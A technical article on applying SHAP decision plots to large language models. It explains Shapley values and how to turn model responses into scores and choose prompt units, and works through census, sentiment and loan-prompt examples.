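# Applying SHAP decision plots to large language models

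## What a decision plot shows and what it needs

A SHAP decision plot is a chart that explains a machine-learning model's prediction as the sum of a base value and the contributions of individual features. It draws the prediction as a line that starts at the base value, moves left or right by one feature's contribution at a time, and ends at the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, as a family of methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is also the name of the Python library that implements these methods and draws the plot. The library's examples of decision plots all use tables of census records, crime statistics or heart patients. Each row is a case, and each column has a name and a meaning that stay the same from row to row. A large language model takes text and returns text, so the plot does not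 apply to it as it stands.

### From text to a probability

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the language model looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, using information from other positions at each layer. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, p(j) = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. These are probabilities for the next token only. To produce a longer response, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

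Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens, including " Kr", "usty" and "ab". The most likely next token was "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, or about 36%. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so predicting each token is a classification with about 200,000 classes. Older explanation methods look applicable to language models because the models can be viewed as classifiers with many classes.

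### Shapley values

The contributions in a decision plot are Shapley values, or approximations to them. Lloyd Shapley's problem, in 1953, was how to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among players who contributed unequally and whose contributions depended on who else was playing. In an explanation the players are the features of one input, and the payoff is the model's output. A coalition S is a subset of the d features that stays in the input while the others are absent. A value function v gives one number, v(S), for every coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is then

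φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight: if the features arrive in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

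A two-word example shows how this works. Suppose a model f scores how favourable a phrase is, with f(empty) = 0, f("not") = −1, f("bad") = −2 and f("not bad") = +1. The words can be added in two orders.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = +2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = +3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | +1 | 0 |

So "not" gets +1 and "bad" gets 0, and together they account for the whole move from 0 to +1. "Bad" gets 0 because it changes the score by two points in either order, but with opposite signs, so the changes cancel. Deleting "bad" from the full phrase would still lower the score from +1 to −1, so a value of 0 doesn't mean that the word is irrelevant or that removing it has no effect.

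Why average over orders rather than divide the credit some other way? The usual answer is axiomatic. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods of this kind, list the four conditions that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full coalition, counted from the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
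- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if the payoff is a weighted sum of two games, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions, and the two-word case shows why. Any value function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of simple games, each worth one point if all members of some group are present and nothing otherwise. For "not bad", the weights are −1 for {"not"}, −2 for {"bad"} and +4 for the pair, which sum to +1 when both words are present. In each simple game, non-members receive nothing by the dummy condition, and members receive equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, these shares add across games, so "not" receives −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" receives −2 + 2 = 0. The pair's four points are an interaction that neither word has alone, and the Shapley value divides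 them equally whether or not an equal split is natural.

What Lundberg and Lee contributed was the link to model explanation in general. They defined a class of explanations that take the form

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the base value. Six existing methods turned out to have this form, among them LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. The sum must equal the model's output for the actual input (local accuracy); a feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness); and if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution must not fall (consistency). The only attributions of this form with all three properties are Shapley values.

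That result holds only for a given value function, and the theorem does not specify which one to use. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the features in S. Because most models cannot accept an input with missing features, they approximated this by filling in the missing values from other data, on the further assumption that the features are independent. Other value functions are legitimate and can give different Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat "the Shapley value of feature i" as underdetermined until the researcher has named the value function. Exact computation also grows as 2 to the power of the number of features (Basu, 2025, *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*), so twelve features already make 4,096 coalitions.

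### How the library draws the line

Given a base value and a set of attributions, the drawing itself is addition. The features stand on the vertical axis, one per row, and the horizontal axis is the model's output. If φ(1) is the attribution in the lowest row, φ(2) the one above it, and so on, the line's position after k rows is

x(k) = φ₀ + φ(1) + … + φ(k).

A decision plot's line starts at the base value, x(0), at the bottom and ends at the prediction, x(d), at the top. The line for "not bad" starts at 0, runs straight up through the row for "bad", and moves one unit to the right in the row for "not".

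Only the two ends of the line are outputs of the model. After the row for "bad" the line stands at 0, yet the model's score for "bad" alone is −2. The positions in between are partial sums of averages and should not be read as steps in the model's processing of the input. Lundberg and Lee's diagram of SHAP values is a little misleading on this point because it shows features entering in a single order, where the intermediate points are real expected outputs. They add in the caption that SHAP values come from averaging over all orders. Rearranging the rows of a decision plot changes the shape of the line but not the length of each step or the position of either end.

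By default, a decision plot orders its rows by importance, with the most important feature at the top. The function computes importance over the cases in that plot, so the order may differ from the order for the whole dataset or for a single case in the plot. In the SHAP notebook of decision-plot examples, one misclassified person's line changes shape when plotted alone, only because the row order changes. A user can instead supply an order, reuse the order and scale of an earlier plot, or choose hierarchical clustering, which places lines with similar paths together.

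A decision plot shows at most 20 rows by default. The hidden attributions still count toward the sum, so when there are more than 20 features, the lines have already spread apart at the lowest visible row instead of meeting at the base value. This happens in the notebook's example, which has 78 rows in total, one for each of twelve features and one for each pair of them. It would be normal with text, since even a short prompt can exceed 20 tokens.

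The function also has a link option, which sets the horizontal scale. A classifier with two classes usually yields log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and its SHAP values are steps in log-odds. Setting link to "logit" relabels the axis in probabilities, which most people find easier to read, but equal steps in log-odds then have unequal widths in probability. A step of +1 takes a probability of 50% to 73%, but it takes 8% only to 19%. The attributions add up in log-odds, not in probabilities, and the notebook advises against using the logit link to spot outliers because it distorts the size of the differences.

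A second function, for models with several outputs, draws one case with a line for each output. The notebook applies it to a model that sorts heart patients into five classes, from no disease to advanced disease. For one patient, the plot shows that the model clearly predicts disease but barely separates classes 3, 4 and 5. Each class has its own base value, so the function starts all the lines from the average of the five and adjusts the attributions so that each line still ends at the model's prediction for that class. A related option lets the user move the base value anywhere, for instance to the cutoff at which a decision changes. Both make the plot easier to read, but moving the start of a line without moving its end changes the steps in between, so the plot no longer shows the original Shapley values.

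### What many lines show together

Like the decision plot, SHAP's *waterfall plot* and force plot can show a single case. The force plot lays the contributions end to end along a horizontal bar and becomes hard to read when many features matter. The decision plot is particularly useful for showing many cases at once.

The notebook's main example is a model that predicts, from twelve columns of census data, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is an ensemble of decision trees that outputs log-odds. The base value, −2.43, is the mean of the model's raw predictions over its training data. It converts to a probability of about 8%, which differs from the average predicted probability because the log-odds were averaged before conversion. For the first person in the test set, the twelve SHAP values sum to −0.76, so the line ends at −3.19, or about 4%.

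One such line gives little more information than a list of numbers. The next plot shows every test case to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.98. The lines form two bundles, with capital gains contributing most to the prediction in one and capital losses in the other. A ranking of features by average importance would include both but would not show that they matter for different people. Among the cases with probabilities between 0.03 and 0.10, two lines are far from the rest, mainly because of age, capital loss and capital gain.

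Another plot uses hypothetical cases, made by copying one person's record and varying only the capital gain, from $0 to $10,000 in steps of $100. Very few of the predictions fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so for this person capital gain acts almost as a switch, with a threshold near $4,300. A few lines broke the pattern. Gains of $0, $3,000 and $3,100 gave higher predictions than their neighbours, and $5,000 gave a lower one. These look like quirks of the model rather than facts about income, and a diagnostic chart should ideally reveal such quirks. The authors caution that the effects are specific to that record and do not generalize.

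The SHAP developers warn in their reference page that too many predictions make the plot unintelligible, and the function has built-in limits that a user must switch off to exceed. But the comparisons above depend far more on each row representing the same feature for every person in the plot, as the capital gain row does in the census example.

### The requirements

The construction of the plot implies five requirements.

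1. One numerical output. Each line ends at one point on a horizontal axis, so there must be one number to explain. The version for several outputs relaxes this only to one number per line.
2. Features that can be removed. A marginal contribution compares the output with and without a feature, and that takes a rule for what the model receives when the feature is absent.
3. Rows with the same meaning for every line. A single line can do without this. Two lines cannot, because a reader compares them row by row.
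4. A stated base value. Every step is relative to the starting point, and a different starting point can redistribute the credit.
5. Attributions that add up. The base value plus all the attributions must equal the output, or the line ends somewhere other than at the prediction.

The fourth can change the credits even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each number gets a credit of one half if the starting point is (0, 0), but the second number gets all the credit if the starting point is (1, 0), because it is the only one that differs from the starting point.

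Whoever makes the plot has to check the fifth themselves, because the plotting function takes a base value and a matrix of attributions but not the model. If those numbers do not sum to the prediction, the function still draws a line, and nothing in the plot shows the error. The notebook runs the check separately. It adds the base value and the twelve SHAP values for the first person and compares the total with the model's raw output, and both are −3.1866.

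Most of these requirements overlap with good practice for any attribution. The first four items in Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist are the output, the feature definition, the baseline, and the value function. They also warn there against comparing token attributions with word attributions, which is close to the third requirement. The requirement that all lines share the same rows is stricter, though, and comes from the plot itself.

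A table such as the census data easily meets the listed requirements. Its columns have names, the classifier's log-odds are a single number, other people's records supply replacement values for an absent feature, and the training data supply an average prediction to start from. For ensembles of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values without going through every coalition. However, columns such as age and length of employment tend to move together, so mixing values from different people can produce a person who is very unlikely to exist. Sarpong and Commey point out that different value functions can then give contradictory explanations. These problems affect which numbers go in the plot, but the plot can still be drawn.

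Most of what a decision plot needs is hard to get from a prompt. A six-token answer to the eight-token question about the Krusty Krab involves six predictions, and attributing each of them to the input tokens gives 48 numbers, but the plot has room for only eight. The fifth token of that question is "usty", and the fifth token of the next prompt will be something unrelated, so the two prompts can't share a row. Removing a word can leave a broken sentence, or a fluent one that means the opposite, and there is no obvious average prompt to use as a starting point. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem", partly because the same input can produce different responses and the right unit of explanation might be a token, a longer span or a whole document. Additivity still holds, because exact Shapley values add up for any value function, whether the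 players are columns in a census table or words in a prompt.

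## Turning a model's response into one number

Anyone drawing a decision plot of a language model must first choose which number the line will end at. The choice matters because a passage in the prompt can make "No" more likely without favouring "No" over "Yes".

### Scores for one token

The simplest case is a single next token j with logit z_j. It has three obvious scores:

- the logit, z_j;
- the log-probability, log p_j = z_j − log Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary;
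- the log-odds, log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) = z_j − log Σ exp(z_k), where the sum leaves out j itself.

The raw logit is the weakest choice. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 2 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a passage had that effect, a plot of a token's logit would show the passage contributing +2, even though the token had become no more likely. The shift cancels in the other two scores.

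Log-probability and log-odds carry the same information about one token, on different scales. The "No" in the Krusty Krab example had a log-probability of −1.018 and log-odds of −0.570, both equivalent to a probability of 36%. The two values are nearly equal for rare tokens, because 1 − p is close to 1. They differ more for likely tokens, because log-probability cannot exceed 0 while log-odds have no upper limit. The plotting function's "logit" link is meant for log-odds, so applying it to the log-probability of "No" would label the end of the line 27% instead of 36%.

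Software packages differ in which score they use by default. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* uses the log-odds of the k most likely next words and treats each word as a class. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the reference page for an open-source explanation library, lists log-probability as the default and probability as the alternative. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, preferred log-probabilities partly because they tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input, and additive explanations fit roughly linear functions better.

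### The difference between two answers

Many useful prompts are classification tasks in disguise: the prompt contains a movie review and asks for "Positive" or "Negative". Here the natural score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers a and b,

log p_a − log p_b = z_a − z_b.

The sum over the vocabulary cancels, leaving the log-odds of a when only a and b are allowed. Decision plots for ordinary two-class classifiers show the same quantity. At zero, a and b are equally likely, and a line that ends to the right of zero means a is more likely. The "logit" link correctly converts the axis to the probability of a when only a and b are allowed.

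The choice can matter a lot. For example, a prompt might tell the model to reply with only one of the two words, and removing that instruction might make the model more likely to start with another word, such as "The".

| | With the instruction | Without it | Change caused by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Positive" | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Probability of "Negative" | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
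| Log-probability of "Positive" | −0.51 | −1.20 | +0.69 |
| Log-odds of "Positive" | +0.41 | −0.85 | +1.25 |
| Difference between the answers | +1.10 | +1.10 | 0 |

The instruction affects the format of the answer but not whether the review is favourable. The first two scores mix format with sentiment. The difference isolates sentiment, which is usually what readers of the plot want to know about. The log-probability is better for studying whether the model follows instructions, where the effect on format matters.

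Captum's tutorial gives a Llama 2 chat model four labelled reviews as examples, followed by a favourable review to classify, and computes Shapley values for the four examples. All four made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. Three are labelled "Negative", so they may have made the model more likely to give that answer. But the favourable example also lowered the probability of "Positive", and the score for "Positive" alone cannot show whether the lost probability went to "Negative" or to some other way of starting the reply. The difference between the scores for "Positive" and "Negative" would distinguish these two possibilities.

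Shapley values are linear, so those of the difference equal the values for a minus the values for b, provided both use the same coalitions and masking. If an answer has several spellings, such as "Positive" and "positive", their probabilities should be added before taking the logarithm. An answer with more tokens tends to have a lower probability, so single-token labels are the cleanest choice.

### Scoring a whole response

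For a longer response the trouble is that removing part of the prompt may lead the model to write something else entirely. Teacher forcing avoids this by keeping the response fixed. The software takes the original response y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, places it after the altered prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each response token in turn, with the earlier response tokens supplied. The model generates no new text. If x_S is the prompt with only the parts in coalition S left in, the value function is

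v(S) = log p(y | x_S) = Σ log p(y_t | x_S, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the response tokens. The second equality is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact.

This reduces the 48 numbers for the Krusty Krab question to eight. Mindful Modeler describes explaining the first response token, appending it to the prompt, explaining the second while leaving the first untouched, and so on. The tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response, so by linearity their Shapley values add up too. Summing the six values for each input token gives eight attributions, one per row, and the base values sum in the same way. The sum can also cover only part of the response. For example, if a summary mentions a fund of £3.3m, adding the attributions for the tokens in that amount gives a plot of how the prompt supports the figure, given the words before it.

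The log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the response, but this doesn't hold for log-odds. Take a response of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The log-probabilities sum to −0.21, which is the logarithm of 0.81, the probability of the response. The log-odds of the tokens sum to 4.39, but the log-odds of the response are log(0.81/0.19), or 1.45. One can still use the sum of log-odds as the output and compute valid Shapley values for it, but the sum has no simple meaning and gives a lot of weight to tokens whose probability stays near 1. When a token falls from 99.9% to 99%, its log-odds drop by 2.31, about twice the drop for a token that falls from 50% to 25%. The corresponding drops in log-probability are 0.009 and 0.69.

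The SHAP library's teacher-forcing class returns log-odds, which can be mistaken for log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and Wei's group summed the library's attributions across output tokens and described the result as equivalent to explaining the summed log-probability. That equivalence seems inexact, because the library describes its scores as log-odds. The group defined its own score as the mean of the token log-probabilities, which corrects for the length of the response. For a single response, using the mean instead of the sum only divides the base value and every step by the number of output tokens.

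The scored response can be text that the model did not write. In Captum's tutorial, the model completed a sentence about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, with travel, golf and hiking. The tutorial then attributes a different ending, about playing guitar, hiking and spending time with his family. This produces 18 attributions for the whole response and a 15-by-18 table for its individual tokens. A similar SHAP notebook explains the word "vodka" in a sentence chosen by the user. If the user supplies no response, Captum generates one of up to 25 tokens without random sampling. Captum can score the response token by token, as in real generation, or in a single pass, which is faster but may give slightly different logits. Its LIME and KernelSHAP methods return attributions only for the whole response.

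Teacher forcing has two side effects that matter when reading the plot. First, it scores one exact wording, so the score drops if a change to the prompt leads the model to say the same thing in other words. Second, the supplied response tokens help predict the tokens after them, which can hide the prompt's influence. Once "Welsh Rugby" is in place, "Union" is likely whatever the article said, so the prompt gets little credit for "Union", even if the prompt was the reason the response was about Welsh rugby. That influence shows up in the scores of the earlier tokens, which is another reason to prefer the sum to the score of any single late token.

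### When the model returns only text

Without probabilities, the usual substitute is to let the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measure how close it is to the original:

v(S) = similarity(f(x_S), y),

where f(x_S) is the new response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any function that maps output text to a number a scalarizer, and they compared several. One is the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the two responses. BERTScore matches the individual tokens of the two by their contextual vectors. BARTScore feeds the new response to an auxiliary model and computes how likely that model would be to write the original one. An entailment score comes from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

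The text-only substitutes do not reproduce the log-probability attributions. Their rankings all clearly differed from the log-probability rankings on DistilBART, a 306-million-parameter summarization model, and on a 770-million-parameter question-answering model. BERTScore came closest on the summaries. The log-probability attributions also performed best when evaluated with the other scores, and the authors recommend using log-probabilities wherever they are available. However, in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 55% to 60% thought the BERTScore explanations were more faithful, against about 35% for log-probability. The authors acknowledge that this measures how convincing an explanation looks. Both models are small by current standards, but a more recent comparison also found that results depend on the score. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language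 Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), simple string matching had an advantage under length-normalized log-likelihood, which rewards verbatim phrasing, and the methods ranked differently under an entailment score.

SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* notebook compares the two routes on a worked example. DistilBART summarizes a news article about Welsh rugby in one sentence, which begins with "New" and names the new chairman of the Welsh Rugby Union. The notebook explains each output token twice. The first run uses teacher forcing to get log-odds from the model's own decoder. The second treats the model as a function that returns only text, so a separate similarity model takes the summary of the masked article as input and computes the log-odds of the original summary. In this example, the similarity model is also DistilBART, with a summary as input instead of the usual article.

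| Output token "New", in log-odds | Decoder | Similarity model |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −6.11 | −6.39 |
| Value for the full article | −1.22 | −3.20 |
| Total rise | 4.89 | 3.19 |
| Sentence on Davies becoming chairman (three passages) | 2.80 | 0.63 |
| Passage on two players joining a Paris club | 0.01 | 0.33 |

In the decoder run, the top passage is the clause about Gareth Davies succeeding the deposed chairman, and the sentence containing it accounts for 57% of the rise. That is a sensible explanation for the word "New". In the similarity run, the credit is spread much more evenly, and the same sentence gets 20%. The top passage in that run is about two players who had joined the club Racing before the 2013–14 season, which has no obvious connection to a new chairman.

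The differences in the base value and in the ranking could come from the similarity model's score, the masking or both, because the masking probably changed between the two runs too. The second run replaces removed text with "..." and collapses neighbouring gaps into one. The first run uses the default, which according to SHAP's reference page is the tokenizer's own mask token if it has one. Tokenizers of the BART family normally do. The two runs also divided the article into slightly different passages. The notebook has no third run that uses the decoder's score with the second run's masking, which would help separate the effects of the score and the masking.

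At the right-hand end of the line, the full article is present and nothing is masked, so the gap between −1.22 and −3.20 (23% and 4% as probabilities) comes from the score alone. The second line ends at a number that DistilBART never assigned to "New" as a summary of this article. The additivity check still passes in both runs, because the attributions add up to the total rise, apart from rounding. The check tests only the arithmetic, so it can't detect that the number being explained is a poor stand-in for the model's response.

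The most serious weakness of similarity scores is that they can miss a reversed answer in nearly the same words. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share a subject and most of their words, so a score based on word overlap or text embeddings may rate them as close. The passage that reversed the advice would then get little credit. An entailment score is better suited to this case, but it can also be low because the new response left out a detail. If the answer can be reduced to a label, it is safer to extract the label from each response and compare labels.

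Generated text also doesn't show gradual changes in probability. If the model always writes its most likely token, removing a passage may cut the probability of "No" from 95% to 55% without changing the response, so the passage gets an attribution of zero. Mindful Modeler makes the same point about explaining closed models from their final choice, and predicts that the explanations will be much rougher.

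In a decision plot based on similarity, every prompt's line ends at 1 when generation is deterministic, because the original response has a cosine similarity of 1 to itself. The plot can still show which passages each response depends on, but not how the predictions differ between prompts, which is the main reason to draw several lines together. Using labels keeps that information, because different prompts can end at different labels or, with repeated sampling, at different label frequencies. TokenSHAP, a sampling method for language models, also relies on similarity to the original response.

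### Answers that follow sampled reasoning

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning varies from one run to the next. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then an average over everything the model might have reasoned:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts r. Nobody can compute that sum, and each way around it explains something different.

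The method that takes the least compute is to keep the original reasoning fixed and apply teacher forcing only to the answer. Suppose the prompt asks whether 391 is prime, the reasoning finds that 391 is 17 × 23, and the answer is "No". With that reasoning fixed, removing "391" from the question would hardly change the probability of "No", and the attributions would be close to zero across the whole prompt. They would correctly describe the prompt's direct effect on the answer but miss its effect through the reasoning, which is nearly all of the prompt's effect in this example.

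Scoring the reasoning and the answer together brings that effect back, since log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r). But the plot then mostly explains why the model phrased its reasoning as it did, because the reasoning has many more tokens than the answer. If removing a passage lowers the log-probability of each of 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01, the total falls by 20, far more than the log-probability of a one-word answer would plausibly change.

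Explaining "why did the model answer No?" in the sense most people mean requires new reasoning for each version of the prompt. After part of the prompt is removed, the model reasons and answers many times, and v(S) is the share of runs that end in "No". This captures both the prompt's direct effect on the answer and its effect through the reasoning, but it is slow and noisy. At a true share of 50%, fifty runs leave a standard error of 7 percentage points, and fifty runs for each of the 4,096 coalitions of twelve features require about 205,000 responses. Resampling a coalition each time it recurs also breaks exact additivity. The plain share is a more practical axis here than log-probability, despite the latter's advantages elsewhere, because a share of zero has no logarithm.

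If the model returns the answer's probability after each reasoning text, averaging those probabilities is less noisy than counting answers. Taking the logarithm before averaging gives a different result from taking it afterward. If half the reasoning texts lead to a 99% probability of "No" and half to 1%, the average is 50%, and its natural logarithm is −0.69. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −2.31, which corresponds to 10%.

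Turning off reasoning, where a model allows it, makes the ordinary scores usable again. But the resulting plot describes the model without reasoning, which may reach its answers differently.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

All of these scores are available for models with open weights, because the user can run the model and read every logit. As of 2026, access to them is patchy for the large commercial models and seems to be getting worse.

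Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability settings as ignored. A request that includes them goes through without an error but returns no probabilities.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but appears to have since withdrawn them for some newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support them, although the same requests had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, while the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

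Whether OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities depends on the model and on whether it reasons. In spring 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 when they set the reasoning effort to "none". Some requests for the alternatives to the chosen token failed with server errors, and other models in the GPT-5 series returned an error saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, who wanted log-probabilities for classification labels, got an empty list when the request also fixed the answer's format. These user tests may reflect temporary faults. Among the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol does not support the "none" setting, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, and the lowest setting listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low". If log-probabilities are still available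 only with reasoning turned off, neither model returns them.

Providers that return log-probabilities give them for the tokens the model has just written, sometimes with a few likely alternatives. This is not enough for teacher forcing, which needs the probability of a fixed response even when an altered prompt makes that response very unlikely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assumed access to the whole vocabulary. For a one-word classification, the returned log-probabilities can be enough if they cover both answers. If only the chosen answer a is returned, its log-odds still give a lower limit for the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, because the other answer's probability can be at most 1 − p_a.

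## Choosing which parts of the prompt get a row

After choosing the score that the plot will explain, the analyst has to decide which parts of the prompt get a row. Suppose a bank uses this prompt: "Income: $85,000. Debt: $5,000. Purpose: a car for work. Should the bank approve this loan? Answer Yes or No." The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Depending on how much text each row covers, this prompt can produce anywhere from three rows to more than thirty.

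| Unit | What a row means | Rows for the loan prompt | Does the row exist in another prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A piece of text at one position | About 33 | Not in any useful sense |
| Word | One word at one position | 19 | Only if the word recurs, perhaps in another role |
| Sentence | One statement or instruction | 5 | Only if the sentence recurs |
| Retrieved passage | One text that a search added to the prompt | None here, otherwise one per passage | Only if the search returns the same passage |
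| Template field | Whatever fills a named slot | 3 | Yes, in every prompt with the same template |
| Concept | A word with a meaning of its own, such as "debt" | About 9 | Only if both prompts mention it |

### Rows that belong to one prompt

Giving each token its own row would match the units that the model processes. But the loan prompt has more tokens than the 20 rows that a decision plot shows by default, and about a dozen of those tokens are punctuation marks or dollar signs.

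The problem is worse with a second prompt, because the same row can hold a different word. Suppose the next applicant wants the money for "a wedding" instead of "a car for work". If each of these words is one token, everything after the purpose moves up by two places, and the row that held "Should" for the first applicant holds "bank" for the second. The plotting function would still draw both lines, and if many lines turned at row 22, they would look like a pattern but mean nothing. Adding the applicant's name at the start would shift every row.

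Each row could represent a word instead of a position. Every prompt that contains "debt" would then have an attribution in the "debt" row, and the other prompts would have zero there. This is an improvement, but "debt" plays different roles in "no debt" and "heavy debt", and a word that occurs twice needs its two attributions added. Most rows would also be zero for most prompts, whereas everyone in the census data has an age.

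Splitting a prompt into sentences gives fewer rows than splitting it into words, and the rows are easier to read. Which split gives better attributions depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces how earlier turns influence later ones in conversations with AI agents, compared the two on 20 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sentences worked better when the attributions came from averaged attention weights. Words worked better with AttnTrace, a method that scores segments by repeatedly sampling parts of the context. On one benchmark, using words raised the share of true sources AttnTrace found by 0.28. However, words needed so many more model runs that *Tokengeist* uses sentences throughout.

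When a system answers from search results, each retrieved passage can be a row. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for a generated answer among its sources, treating each source as a player. Its value function comes from a language model's ratings of how relevant each source is to each key point of the answer, so a line built on it would end at a rating rather than a probability. A passage row shows which source mattered, but not which statement in it. Across prompts, "first search result" has a consistent meaning only as a rank, so lines in that row could show whether the model relies on the top result regardless of its topic.

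### Fields as columns

The loan prompt is, in effect, a table row written out as text. Only the income, debt and purpose change from one applicant to the next. If those three fields are the features and the surrounding text stays in place, the plot has the same three rows for every applicant. The "debt" row then works like a column in the census data, giving the effect of whatever that applicant's prompt has in the debt field. Some made-up attributions show how the lines for three applicants would compare.

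| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Purpose | a car for work: +0.6 | a car for work: +0.5 | a wedding: +0.3 |
| Debt | $5,000: +1.0 | $4,000: +0.8 | $60,000: −1.8 |
| Income | $85,000: +1.4 | $31,000: −1.5 | $88,000: +1.3 |
| End of the line | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

All three lines start at −1.0 because the prompts are identical when the fields are blank. B and C end at the same score, which is a 23% probability of "Yes" when only the two answers are allowed, but they take different paths. Low income pulls B's line to the left, while C's line moves right in the income row after a large debt has pulled it much further left. The census plot showed the same kind of difference between people with capital gains and people with capital losses. Each row shows the same field for every prompt, but a field's effect depends on the other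 fields, so "A car for work" gets +0.6 for A and +0.5 for B.

A field's row can also hide opposing effects within the field. If the purpose field held a paragraph in which one sentence helped the applicant and another hurt them, the row would show only the net effect.

Several published designs have parts that recur in this way. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-part template for its sentiment test, and compares the importance of the movie-review sentence with that of the fixed instruction. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five components of an agent's scaffolding (the instructions and other support around the model) as players. Five players have only 32 coalitions, so the paper could compute exact Shapley values.

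Parts chosen by meaning don't always recur across prompts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides each prompt into three semantic components and removes them one at a time to test whether a model can tell which one most affects its answer. In a word problem about two people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, one component is the puzzle's size and the speed at which they work. Removing it changed one answer in five. Few other prompts would have a row for puzzle size. A broader label, such as "facts given", would fit most word problems but tell the reader less.

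### Merging parts can move credit

Income and debt could share a single row called "finances". We can compute its attribution by adding the Shapley values of the two fields, or by treating finances as one player whose fields always enter or leave together. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) compared the two approaches and showed that they can disagree. They disagree for the scores below, which produce the attributions given for applicant A.

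| Fields present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Income | −0.2 |
| Debt | −0.6 |
| Purpose | −0.8 |
| Income and debt | +0.6 |
| Income and purpose | 0.0 |
| Debt and purpose | −0.4 |
| All three | +2.0 |

The separate values for the two finance rows sum to 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4. When the rows are merged into one player, finances adds 1.6 if it comes first (from −1.0 to +0.6) and 2.8 if it comes after purpose (from −0.8 to +2.0), for an average of 2.2. The line ends at +2.0 in both cases, so merging the finance rows also raises the value for purpose by a third, from +0.6 to +0.8.

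The difference comes from an interaction among all three fields. The model is much more likely to answer "Yes" to a complete application, and the score for all three fields is 1.2 higher than the effects of single fields and pairs would predict. With three players, each gets a third of this extra 1.2, so income and debt together get 0.8. Merging them into finances leaves two players who each get half, so finances gets only 0.6. An interaction between only two fields doesn't cause this difference, because it either stays inside the merged group or splits in half between two groups, as it did between the two fields before merging.

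Jullum and colleagues proved that the two approaches agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their value function is the expected output given the features present. If the software blanks a field instead, the first condition is enough. In their simulations with independent features, the approaches also agreed for a linear model with products of features from different groups, as the arithmetic above predicts. They differed widely for a nonlinear model whose interactions were also between pairs of features. The arithmetic predicts agreement there too, so that result is hard to explain, though sampling error may have contributed.

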